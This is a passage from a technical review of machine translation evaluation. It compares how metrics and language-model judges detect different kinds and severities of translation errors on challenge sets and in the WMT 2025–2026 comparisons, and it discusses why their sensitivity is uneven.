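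Errors that a metric hardly penalises can survive this selection, so researchers can find them by examining the output. In translations between English and German, Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names. Training it on artificial examples did not fully remove the weakness. The similar experiment by Glushkova and colleagues fits this result.

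### Finding the faulty words

A score cannot show whether an evaluator lowered it for the right reason. Moghe and colleagues therefore extended ACES into Span-ACES, which marks the error span in every incorrect translation. A program marked most spans by comparing the incorrect translation with the good one or with the reference. For four kinds of error, where the versions could also differ in harmless ways, seven professional translators or linguists marked the spans by hand. An omission leaves no words to mark, so an empty pair of tags marks where the text is missing.

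In a pilot, four people independently marked 100 examples and all agreed on 90 of the 110 spans. Most of the disagreements were slips, such as marking one extra word. People can therefore find these errors consistently when they know what type to look for.

Moghe and colleagues tested GEMBA-MQM, xCOMET-XL, and versions of COMET-22 and a similar metric, UniTE, that they had adapted to mark words. The best automatic result was an F1 score of 26.9 out of 100. F1 is high only if an evaluator finds most of the marked errors and marks little else.

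The annotations may explain part of the low score. Span-ACES marks only the kind of error each example is meant to test. Many of the translations come from real systems and contain other errors, so an evaluator that correctly marks one of these loses points. People would have to check the extra marks to learn how often this happens.

### Errors in translations of Classical Chinese

ACES uses mostly modern texts. Quinjica and colleagues tested more recent evaluators, including MetricX-24 and GEMBA prompts run on GPT-5-mini, on translations of Classical Chinese. GPT-4o-mini translated the passages, which came from the Chinese Text Project, a digital library. The reference translations were by James Legge, a 19th-century scholar, so their style is often very different from that of a modern translation.

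The reported test size of 1,031 minimal pairs with errors and 334 with harmless variations includes pairs that the two specialists rejected. According to the annotation table, they accepted 823 of the error pairs and rejected 208, and they accepted 265 of the harmless pairs and rejected 69.

For COMET, the 11 published estimates average 0.001 when weighted by the number of accepted pairs, and −0.02 when the rejected pairs are included. This suggests that the analysis used only the accepted pairs. The near-zero average also shows that the standardisation moved zero to the average drop, since z-scoring produces such an average when it subtracts the mean.

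The negative estimates therefore don't support Quinjica and colleagues' conclusion that BLEU, chrF and the GEMBA judges scored translations with missing subjects or objects above the originals.

The harmless variations provide a better baseline, so each number in the table is the estimate for an error minus the average estimate for the three harmless variations. Zero means the error lowered the score as much as the harmless variations did on average. COMET-22, xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24 had the source and the reference, while GEMBA-MQM had only the source. The metrics use different units, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

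| Error | COMET-22 | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in modern Chinese | 2.64 | 1.41 | −0.89 | 1.22 |
| Wrong pronoun | 0.61 | 0.40 | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| Missing subject | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Wrong word | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Modern sense of an old word | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Wrong title | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Wrong tense | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

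Quinjica and colleagues report that no metric reliably detected wrong titles or wrong tenses. The table supports a weaker claim, that all four evaluators deducted little for these errors. COMET-22's deductions for them were too close to its deductions for harmless changes to tell apart. MetricX-24 deducted more for a wrong title than for a harmless change, but the difference was only about a fifth of the difference for a wrong pronoun. chrF deducted no more for a wrong pronoun, title or tense than for a harmless change.

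The wrong titles are more worrying. Changing "the duke of the state of Zhao" to "the king of the state of Zhao" alters one word and the English is still fluent, but it could mislead a historian about who held power. A reader who doesn't know Classical Chinese couldn't spot the mistake from the translation.

A small deduction for tense is easier to defend. Classical Chinese doesn't mark tense, so translators infer it from context, and their choice often can't be proved wrong from the source. In one example, "I am not concerned that I am not known" became "I am not concerned that I was not known". The second version is less natural, but some tense changes may be minor errors or even acceptable readings.

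Quinjica and colleagues judged MetricX-24 the best metric overall. It was especially sensitive to wrong pronouns and also penalised missing subjects and objects. Its main weakness was output in modern Chinese.

Resemblance to the Chinese source can't be the main reason for MetricX-24's low estimate for the Chinese output, because the estimate was even lower when the metric received only the reference and the translation. Quinjica and colleagues call this leniency toward the wrong language a known weakness of metrics built on multilingual language models, though COMET-22, which is also built on one, penalised the Chinese output heavily. Without a reference, xCOMET penalised the wrong language about as much as a harmless change.

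The metrics were also tested on gross failures. MetricX-24 scored the original translation above an unrelated one 96% of the time and above a word-shuffled version every time. BLEU scored it above the shuffled version only 58% of the time.

### The WMT challenge sets of 2025 and 2026

WMT invites research teams to submit challenge sets, which evaluator developers must then score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes four sets from 2025.

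The CoDrift dataset contains 3,326 translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. Its developers used language models to vary how long the continuation was and how closely it kept to the topic. The metrics CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave these translations high scores.

This result limits what developers can infer from MetricX-24's success with fluent but wholly unrelated sentences in its own tests. A sentence that is wrong from the first word is easier to detect than one that starts faithfully and then adds invented content. CoDrift's result is also consistent with the weak results for additions in ACES, where the invented content is only a few words long.

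GAMBIT+ tests whether evaluators score masculine and feminine translations differently. Its English, Turkish and Finnish sources name an occupation without giving the person's gender. Each source has a masculine and a feminine translation in 11 languages that mark gender grammatically. Both translations are equally faithful, so they should get nearly the same score.

Every evaluator in the analysis scored the masculine and feminine versions differently. The average normalised gap was over 100% for the evaluator UvA-MT and under 4% for the Polycand evaluators. Most evaluators scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

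These pairs contain no errors, but the same preference could make an evaluator miss one where the source does specify gender. ACES includes the German sentence "Der Manager feuerte die Bäckerin" ("The manager fired the female baker"), with the reference "The manager fired the baker". The evaluator has to choose between "female baker" and "male baker", and only the source shows which is correct. Moghe and colleagues found that most metrics tended to disregard the source. An evaluator that disregards it and favours masculine forms for bakers will choose the wrong translation.

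MSLC25 uses 369 items to test how evaluators handle unusual cases. Some evaluators gave unexpected scores to empty texts. The set also includes a few translations in the wrong language or a mixture of languages, but these experiments were intended only as a proof of concept.

SSA-MTE has 12,768 human ratings of accuracy across 11 language pairs with African languages. It measures how well evaluators' scores correlate with human ratings, but does not separate kinds of error. For most evaluators the correlation was below 0.4, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa it was around 0.1. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest neural entry trained on human ratings. An evaluator whose scores correlate so weakly with accuracy ratings is unlikely to detect a particular mistranslation reliably, so detection rates measured on well-resourced languages probably overstate how many errors evaluators catch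 in these language pairs.

WMT (2026) extended its call for challenge sets to a new task, in which evaluators decide whether a translation is free of errors. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists FECE, a set about correcting specific errors; AGGREE, which tests scores for individual segments; and QEbreak, an audit of how differently metrics treat omissions and additions.

QEbreak's developer registered the audit in advance, which normally means fixing the questions and the analysis before seeing the results. This is useful because ACES, with 68 kinds of error and dozens of metrics, allows thousands of comparisons, and some striking gaps will appear by chance. The gap between omissions and additions in ACES is large enough to deserve its own test.

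### Results by kind of error and evaluator

The percentages below are detection rates from the 2023 run of ACES, which counted ties as failures. This particularly disadvantages GEMBA-MQM. The 2026 entries given in words come from the Classical Chinese study and compare deductions for errors with deductions for harmless changes. A dash means the test in that row did not cover that evaluator family.

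| Kind of error | String overlap | Trained metrics | Language-model judges | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, name, date or unit; nonsense word | 29% | COMET-22 56%, MetricX-23 83% | 65% | 2023: BLEU, public COMET-22, MetricX-23, GEMBA-MQM on GPT-4 |
| Addition | 87% | COMET-22 65%, MetricX-23 49% | About 50% | As above |
| Omission | 71% | COMET-22 91%, MetricX-23 78% | 64% | As above |
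| Too general a word | 7% | COMET-22 63%, MetricX-23 79% | 64% | As above |
| Wrong pronoun | No more than harmless changes | Clearly more, especially MetricX-24 | Clearly more | 2026: chrF, COMET-22, xCOMET-XL, MetricX-24, GEMBA-MQM on GPT-5-mini |
| Wrong title | No more than harmless changes | COMET-22 hardly more, MetricX-24 slightly more | Slightly more | As above |
| Wrong tense | No more than harmless changes | Hardly or slightly more | Slightly more | As above |
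| Output in the wrong language | Far more | COMET-22 far more, MetricX-24 less | Far more | As above |
| Faithful opening, irrelevant continuation | – | Often high scores | – | 2025: CometKiwi, MetricX, ReMedy |

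## Do language models acting as judges separate types and severities better?

Language-model judges can now find serious translation errors about as reliably as a human expert, and far more reliably than xCOMET. They grade severity no better than experts, and they are much worse than people on minor errors, especially in punctuation and style.

### How a judge's error list becomes a score

GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM list errors with types and severities, and fixed weights turn the list into a score. The table shows possible labels and the resulting scores for "no fewer than" in the tablet instruction, assuming the correct label is a critical accuracy error and the weights are 1, 5 and 25 for minor, major and critical errors.

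| Judge's entry | What went wrong | Points deducted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, critical | Nothing | 25 |
| None | Missed error | 0 |
| Fluency, critical | Wrong type | 25 |
| Accuracy, minor | Wrong severity | 1 |

Labeling an error with the wrong type doesn't change the score, because the weights don't depend on type, so only someone who reads the list of errors would notice the mistake. Labeling it with the wrong severity distorts the score almost as much as missing the error altogether.

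The program can also misread a correct list. Jawade and Wolfe (2026), in *TQLite*, found formatting errors in about 10% of GPT-4's answers to the GEMBA-MQM prompt and in 85% of the answers from Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. With the same answers, minor changes to the program that read them could substantially raise or lower the measured accuracy. They also found that asking GPT-4o for its list in a stricter format, the standard data format JSON, lowered the share of system pairs it ranked correctly from 86% to 82%.

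Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, asked four models to quote each error and give its position in the text. At least 80% of the positions did not match the quoted words, so the researchers had to search the text for those words instead.

The exact weights seem to matter less than the list. When Zhan and colleagues changed them, average agreement with human rankings moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points for the two larger models they tested. The original weights may already have been good, or agreement on rankings may be too crude a test to show the difference.

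Most evidence on how current judges treat type and severity comes from natural errors. The crossed test in *Penalizing Length* included AutoMQM, and Quinjica and colleagues ran GEMBA prompts on GPT-5-mini. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) damaged 1,000 segments in Northern Sámi with random punctuation errors, omissions, additions and pieces of source text. They used these segments to help develop a prompt for GPT-5.4 but did not report results by kind of error. Neither speaks Northern Sámi, so they could not have graded each error's severity.

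A judge's labels for natural errors can only be checked against what people marked, and people often disagree. The human figures below therefore matter as much as the judges' figures.

### Finding serious errors and grading them

*Beyond Prompts*, written mostly by Yandex researchers, is the most detailed study of these judges. It used 300 English texts, each with two Russian translations. Three linguists from a pool of 35 professionals independently marked the errors in each translation and graded their severity from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as major. The researchers compared each judge with two of the three sets of marks and averaged the results. They compared the third set with the same two in the same way.

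In this test, a judge counts as finding an error if its mark shares at least one character with the linguist's mark. The table gives percentages. The last column shows the share of errors the judge called major that overlapped with an error a linguist also graded major.

| Evaluator | Major errors found | Found and graded 3 or higher | Major labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 65.3 | 54.0 | 65.3 |
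| GPT-5.4 | 74.7 | 61.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2 | 56.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8 | 56.8 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7 | 53.4 | 15.3 |
| GEMBA-MQM on GPT-5.4 | 45.0 | – | 51.0 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 33.5 | – | 36.8 |

The five models named without GEMBA-MQM used ORBIT-SC, the best of the researchers' set-ups that send the model one request per translation. GPT-5.4 found 30 percentage points more of the major errors with ORBIT-SC than with the GEMBA-MQM prompt.

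Out of 100 major errors, GPT-5.4 missed about 25, found 13 but graded them 1 or 2, and graded the other 61 at least 3. It therefore underrated 18% of the major errors it found. The third expert underrated 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 21%. GPT-5.4 beat the expert by finding more errors, and graded them about equally well.

Even the 61% is an overestimate, because it includes major errors that GPT-5.4 grades as 3. The table counts these as roughly right, but the researchers convert a 3 to a minor error in MQM, so each one would lower the score by 1 point instead of 5.

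A judge can also catch more serious errors by labelling more errors as serious. GPT-5.4 marked 1.55 major errors per translation, compared with 1.01 for the expert and 0.90 for the earlier GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 underrated 30% of the major errors it found. GPT-5.4 underrated a much smaller share, but slightly fewer of GPT-5.4's major labels were right, as a proportion of the total. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked more than six major errors per translation, and the linguists confirmed only 15% of them.

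A newer model isn't always a better judge. GPT-4.1 found 73% of the major errors, while GPT-5.2 found 65%.

Two features of the study favour the judges. The researchers chose their prompt by comparing results on the same 600 translations, so some of its advantage may be luck. The judges also often marked longer stretches of text than the linguists, which makes it easier to share a character with a real error. When the researchers gave only partial credit for a partial overlap, the expert's F1 score was about 40%, compared with 39.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models had scored slightly higher than the expert on the looser measure.

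Results in other language pairs make luck a less likely explanation. With the same prompt, ORBIT-SC found 58% of major errors in English–German translations and 69% in Chinese–English ones. A second human annotator found 49% and 63%.

Combining several models gave the strongest overall results. In ORBIT-MC, Claude Opus 4.6 merges its own error list with those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The merged list included 82% of the major errors, and 71% of its "major" labels were right. Marking 10,000 segments this way costs about $1,720, compared with $85 for GPT-5.4 alone and $48,920 for one professional linguist.

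### Instructions and worked examples

Much of a judge's apparent ability depends on its prompt. *Beyond Prompts* tested several sets of instructions on GPT-5.2, first without worked examples and then with two that a group of linguists had annotated together. The exception is GEMBA-MQM, whose first result used its own three examples. The figures are the percentages of major errors found.

| Instructions | First test | With two agreed examples |
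|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 39.6 | 49.5 |
| Short task description and severity scale | 46.3 | 64.8 |
| Full definitions of each error type | 42.2 | 63.6 |
| Full definitions with short illustrations | 52.9 | 63.4 |

Prompts with longer definitions but no examples detected fewer major errors than the short description did. Once the prompt included two good examples, the three sets of new instructions performed almost equally, and ORBIT-SC uses the shortest set.

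The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. With examples from ordinary WMT annotations, the F1 score for all errors fell to 37.0%, below the 39.3% that the same instructions reached without examples. A likely reason is that WMT annotators mark few errors. On the Russian translations, they found only 12% of the errors that the linguists marked, so their examples may teach a judge to overlook errors too. WMT's English–Russian annotators spent about a minute on each segment, while the linguists spent a median of 14 minutes.

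This may also explain why Almaghout and colleagues saw no improvement in agreement with people when they added examples to their prompts. Or the models may differ in how they respond. Jawade and Wolfe found that the original GEMBA-MQM prompt worked best with GPT-4, and that even the newer GPT-4o did worse with it. A weak result for a judge can therefore come from the model, the instructions or the examples, and a study that tests only one prompt can't show which.

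### Accuracy and fluency as separate judgments

ORBIT also gives each translation separate ratings for accuracy and fluency. The researchers checked how often these ratings matched the linguists' choices across the 300 pairs.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
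| GPT-4.1 | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| ORBIT-MC | 67.7% | 73.7% |

With only 300 pairs, each figure could easily be off by five points, so the best judges perform about as well as the expert. GPT-4.1 is clearly behind even though it found more major errors than the expert did, so finding errors evidently doesn't guarantee good overall judgments.

Showing the judge both translations at once improved these rankings. GPT-5.4's agreement on fluency rose from 65.0% to 70.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash's agreement on accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.0%. But the judges also marked fewer of the errors. The share of major errors that Gemini 3 Flash found fell from 62% to 56%. Showing both translations is therefore better for choosing between them, but submitting them one at a time is better for finding major errors.

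A judge can reach high agreement on both ratings without telling accuracy from fluency, because when one translation is better in both respects, a single judgment of overall quality gets both answers right. Pairs in which one translation is more accurate and the other more fluent would be a better test, but the study doesn't report results for them separately.

The labels on individual errors are more direct evidence. Almaghout and colleagues at Apple compared four models with human annotators on English–German and Chinese–English translations from 2023. The table gives F1 scores. Two marks counted as a match only if they overlapped and had the same severity (first two rows) or the same type (other rows).

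| Label | Two humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
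| Awkward wording | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Spelling | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Most of the models come close to human agreement on major errors and mistranslations. They reach about half that level or less on minor errors, and hardly agree with people on punctuation. Three of the four models also do badly on omissions, which are accuracy errors, so the weakness isn't limited to fluency. Gemini 2.5 Flash matches people on grammar, which is a fluency category.

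Spelling and punctuation errors are usually minor, so the table can't show whether the models do poorly on them because of their type or their severity. Mislabeling also lowers scores, since a judge that finds a comma error but calls it grammar fails in the rows for both types. Human agreement is also low. Even when Almaghout and colleagues ignored the labels and required only that the marked errors overlap, two people reached only 0.51, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.43.

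The Apple study used simple prompts without worked examples, and switched off extended reasoning or kept it low in the three open models. Its results are a reasonable guide to how cheap, ready-made judges perform, but they probably understate what a carefully prompted frontier model can do.

Hiding the source text during the fluency check is one way to stop a judge from confusing accuracy errors with fluency errors. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompt GPT-4.1-mini three times. The accuracy pass gets the source and the translation, the fluency pass gets only the translation, and a third pass checks the whole translated document for inconsistent names and terms. In a German translation of a Czech news story, the fluency pass caught a noun with the wrong gender. The accuracy pass caught "Tradition der Pilger" ("tradition of the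 pilgrims"), where the source was about making metal files.

In the tablet example, "no fewer than" is fluent, so only the accuracy pass should mark it. Errors that could count as either type are harder to separate. In the Croatian "website provide" from the study by Klubička and colleagues, the accuracy pass could mark the singular noun and the fluency pass could mark the broken agreement, and FACET would then deduct twice for the same mistake.

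FACET also makes it hard for a pure fluency error to count as serious. All three passes use the same severity scale from 1 to 4, and the two highest grades are for errors that distort meaning. A sentence that reads badly but is still clear should therefore get at most a 2. The score is the sum of the grades, so a serious mistranslation graded 4 adds as much to the score as four trivial slips graded 1.

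Kim and colleagues wrote their paper before WMT released the human labels, so they could not measure how often FACET's labels were right. They found that the third pass changed 10% of the scores but hardly affected the ranking of the systems. On average, FACET ranked human-corrected machine translations first, far ahead of translations that people had written from scratch. It may have rewarded the extra polish of the corrected translations, or penalised the freer wording of those written from scratch.

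The ORBIT researchers tried a similar split with GPT-5.4, with little benefit. The model looked for errors of meaning in one pass and all other errors in another. Together, the two passes found 77% of the major errors, slightly more than the 75% found in a single pass. But the share of correct marks fell from 46% to 38%, partly because the two lists overlapped and contradicted each other. Using a model to merge the lists raised the share of correct marks to 51% but lowered the share of major errors found to 64%. With or without merging, the split ranked translations no better for accuracy or fluency than the single pass did. FACET uses a different model and different prompts, so this is only an indirect test of its design.

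### Results of the 2025 and 2026 WMT comparisons

In the 2025 WMT comparison, language-model judges were the best evaluators of whole translation systems but did poorly on individual segments. The table shows average agreement with human rankings over 14 language pairs, where 1 is perfect. The two columns use different measures, so their values can't be compared.

| Evaluator | Whole systems | Translations of one segment |
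|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Lavie and colleagues call the success of chrF and other simple metrics surprising, and note that the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years. Some translation systems had also trained on metrics such as COMET, which can inflate the scores those metrics give them. When these systems were excluded, COMET-22's agreement on whole systems rose to 0.770, still well below GPT-4.1's.

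Ties between round-number scores may explain part of the judges' poor results on segments. GEMBA-v2, which gets finer scores by averaging ten runs, did better on segments than GPT-4.1 even though it uses the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

The comparison also tested how well evaluators recognised catastrophic translations, which people had scored below 10 out of 100. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached an F1 score of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, Claude 4 73% and the reference-based MetricX-25 51%. GEMBA-v2 also uses a language model but reached only 29%, so using one evidently doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will recognise these translations reliably.

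Claude 4 scored a similar 77% for Egyptian Arabic, but this is very weak evidence of skill, because a sentinel evaluator that saw only the source text reached 76%. So many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that flagging nearly all of them gave a good result. Lavie and colleagues also chose the best cut-off for each evaluator after seeing the human scores, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

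In the span-detection task, evaluators had to mark each error and grade it as major or minor. They earned half credit if they marked the right words but gave the wrong severity. All the teams entered language-model judges. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the best judges reached character-level F1 scores of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators.

The measure partly explains why that gap looks so large next to the results for ORBIT. It counts characters instead of errors, and for languages such as Maasai, people often marked the whole segment as wrong. If a person marks all 300 characters of a segment and a judge marks only the worst 30, the judge's F1 score is 18%, even though it correctly flagged the segment.

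*Beyond Prompts* includes three language pairs from the same WMT data and counts errors instead of characters. On these pairs, ORBIT-SC and a second human annotator had similar F1 scores: 28% and 27% for Czech–German, 19% and 23% for English–Italian, and 18% and 17% for English–Chinese. But they made different mistakes. In English–Italian, ORBIT-SC found 74% of the major errors and the second annotator found 37%, but 12% of ORBIT-SC's marks matched an error in the human annotation.

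Some of the other 88% are probably real errors that the WMT annotators missed, given how few they found in Russian. In a separate experiment, linguists who reviewed ORBIT-MC's reports raised their count from 5.6 to 7.0 errors per segment. Their count of major errors rose only from 1.00 to 1.11, so most of the additions were minor. The linguists may have accepted some doubtful suggestions because the report contained them.

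WMT made judging translations in context a main focus for 2026. The results paper, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". In 2025, by contrast, the open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.53 and 0.67 on whole systems, far behind GPT-4.1. A competitive overall score doesn't show that a small model also labels error types and severities well.

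Training can greatly improve small models. Zhan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on artificial examples of human-like marking, which raised its agreement with human rankings by 8.7 points. Jawade and Wolfe trained small models on error lists decided by a majority vote of larger models. The vote removes mistakes that only one large model makes. But if most of the large models underrate the same major error, the small model will learn to underrate it too.

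## Why is the sensitivity uneven?

No single cause explains all of the uneven sensitivity. COMET and similar metrics probably penalise wrong numbers lightly because of how they compare texts. Gaps in the training data better explain why evaluators miss large omissions and unrelated sentences. The greater sensitivity to accuracy than to fluency is harder to explain, partly because BLEU and chrF, which use fixed formulas and no human ratings, show it about as strongly as COMET does.

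### Similar wording, different meaning

A wrong number leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so a similarity measure has few differences to penalize. In the tablet instruction, replacing "two" with "ten" lowers BLEU from 100 to 76 if only words are counted, and so does replacing "glass" with "cup". The scores are the same because both changes break the same number of matching word sequences, and BLEU's formula doesn't account for how serious a wrong dose is.

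This simple kind of similarity doesn't explain why neural evaluators in *DEMETR* deducted more for a repeated word than for a wrong number. The ending "after dinner dinner" adds one unmatched sequence of each length but breaks no matching ones, so the BLEU score falls only to 92. BLEU therefore deducts three times as much for the wrong number as for the repeated word, which is the right order because the wrong number is the more serious error.

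The design of some neural metrics offers a better explanation. Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, present SEScore, a trained metric that borrows part of its design from COMET. It represents each word as a vector, averages the vectors in each text, and compares the two averages. In a sentence of *n* words with average *m*,

shift from replacing a word = (new vector − old vector) ÷ *n*

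shift from adding a word = (added vector − *m*) ÷ (*n* + 1).

The vectors for "two" and "ten" are close together, so swapping one for the other hardly moves the average. The vector for a second "dinner" is probably further from the sentence's average, so adding it moves the average more. This is a simplification, because a real model also recomputes the vectors of the neighbouring words.

The formula predicts that an error matters less in a longer text. Xu and colleagues did find that scores from SEScore, BERTScore, PRISM and COMET match human judgments less closely on long texts, and they suspect that the context dilutes individual errors. MetricX processes the translation and the reference as one text, so it can compare them word by word. It detected many more wrong numbers and names than COMET in *ACES*, though it is also a much larger model.

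If averaging is the problem, extra training examples should help COMET only a little. Amrhein and Sennrich found this when they trained it on artificial errors in numbers and names, and Glushkova and colleagues separately found the same. The version of COMET-22 entered in the 2022 WMT comparison is some evidence against this explanation, because it handled such errors much better than the public version probably does. If better training made a version with the same design reliably penalise wrong numbers, that would refute the explanation.

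Sensitivity also depends on which text an evaluator compares the translation with. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* measured this with 6,902 good translations from *ACES*, replacing either the source or the reference with an unrelated text and leaving the translation unchanged. The translation still matched the other text, so an evaluator that relied equally on the source and the reference should have lowered its score by the same amount in both cases.

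| Metric | Original score | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Reference effect ÷ source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 10.4 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

COMET's scores hardly changed when the source text was about something unrelated. MetricX relied more on the reference than on the source for translations into English (a ratio of 1.7), but about equally on the two for translations out of English.

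A metric that relies on the reference may unfairly penalize a translation when the reference is more specific than the source. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. If the reference makes it Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity may lose points. Wrong numbers are different, because a reference that has "two tablets" is enough to show that "ten tablets" is wrong. Neglect of the source therefore can't explain why reference-based metrics deduct so little for wrong numbers.

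### Rare errors and noisy labels

A trained metric can't learn to penalise an error that hardly occurs in its training data. Juraska and colleagues tested this by training the hybrid MetricX-24, which works with or without a reference, on different mixtures of data. All versions used MQM ratings in the final stage of training. The table shows how often each version preferred the undamaged translation.

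| Added to the MQM ratings | Unrelated sentence | Large part missing | Text pasted in twice | Empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 69% | 88% | 51% |
| Overall quality ratings | 92% | 82% | 100% | 54% |
| Artificial examples | 99% | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Both | 99% | 96% | 99% | 97% |

The overall quality ratings helped even though nobody had chosen them to target these failures. They go back to 2015, so they probably include more bad translations from older systems. The artificial examples helped more, although the final stage used only one of each kind for every 5,000 ordinary examples. Because so few examples had such a large effect, there is strong evidence that the problem was how rarely these failures appeared in the training data.

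Rarity is a weaker explanation for the improvement on doubled text. MetricX-23 scored the normal version higher in only 38% of pairs, while the new metric did so in 88% with neither addition. Juraska and colleagues eventually left their doubled examples out of the training data because the models learned to recognise such text without them. Newer human ratings or changes to the metric's input may have caused the improvement.

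*Penalizing Length* suggests that metrics respond less to fluency errors because human raters disagree more about them. MetricX learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the human score, so its best prediction is the average human score. Suppose annotators deduct one point for each minor error they mark, and half of them mark an awkward phrase while 90% mark a slightly wrong word. The best predictions are then deductions of 0.5 and 0.9 points, so the metric would deduct 1.8 times as much for the wrong word, even though the annotators who mark these errors consider both minor.

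A metric that Shayegh and colleagues trained only on fluency penalties fits this account. On the normalised measure, its sensitivity to fluency was 0.145, compared with 0.206 for a similar metric trained on the full penalties. However, the fluency metric did not use the source or the reference, which may also have lowered its sensitivity.

BLEU and chrF are more sensitive to accuracy errors than to fluency errors, and noisy training labels can't be the reason, since neither metric is trained on labels. Noise in the human marks used for testing could be, because it weakens every evaluator's measured response to fluency errors. Researchers could train a metric on fluency errors that several annotators had agreed on, then test it against equally reliable marks. If the metric were still more sensitive to accuracy errors, noise would not be the cause.

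### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

Some quality-estimation models have the opposite problem and give high scores to fluent translations that are wrong. In *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) trained a model called MonoTransQuest on sources, translations and human ratings, then tested it with and without the source. The source made the model's predictions worse for English–German, where the correlation with human ratings was 0.37 with the source and 0.42 without it. It hardly helped for English–Chinese, where the correlation was 0.42 with the source and 0.37 without it.

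The model may have learned this from the human raters. One of the researchers, a native German speaker, found that 145 of the 1,000 English–German test translations were fluent but did not preserve the meaning. The rating instructions required a score below 70 for such translations, but more than half got higher scores, with an average of 81. The Romanian–English model, by contrast, needed both texts to predict the ratings well. Its data contained many fluent but clearly wrong translations, so fluency alone did not predict the ratings well.

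This seems to contradict the evidence that most metrics penalise accuracy errors more than fluency errors. The lack of a reference translation doesn't explain the discrepancy, because CometKiwi-22 also works without one, and its penalties are weighted towards accuracy errors more than those of most metrics.

Both findings can be true because many accuracy errors, such as an untranslated word or a missing subject, are visible in the translation itself. Suppose half of all accuracy errors are visible and half are hidden, and an evaluator deducts three points for each visible one, nothing for each hidden one, and two points for a fluency error of the same severity. It then deducts an average of 1.5 points for accuracy errors, which is less than for fluency errors. If it deducts six points for each visible accuracy error instead, the average rises to three, which is more than for fluency errors,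 even though the evaluator still misses every hidden mistranslation.

The fluency metric from Shayegh and colleagues shows that evaluators do pick up such visible signs. The metric doesn't use the source text, yet its score moved more than half as much per accuracy point as per fluency point (0.010 against 0.018). Marked fluency errors can't explain this, because the pairs in the accuracy test had equal fluency penalties.

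A direct test would compare accuracy errors that a reader can notice without the source text with equally severe ones that a reader can't. If evaluators deducted the same amount for both, this explanation would fail.

### One score for two qualities

Most evaluators combine accuracy and fluency in one number, although the two can pull in opposite directions. Flamich and colleagues define a system's accuracy by how close its translations are to the source or reference, on average. They define naturalness by how closely its output as a whole resembles ordinary text in the target language. They then look for the most accurate system that reaches a required level of naturalness, *N*:

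*A*(*N*) = highest accuracy of any system with naturalness of at least *N*.

A stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from, so *A*(*N*) can't increase as *N* rises. If the measure of naturalness is convex, each further gain in naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous gain of the same size.

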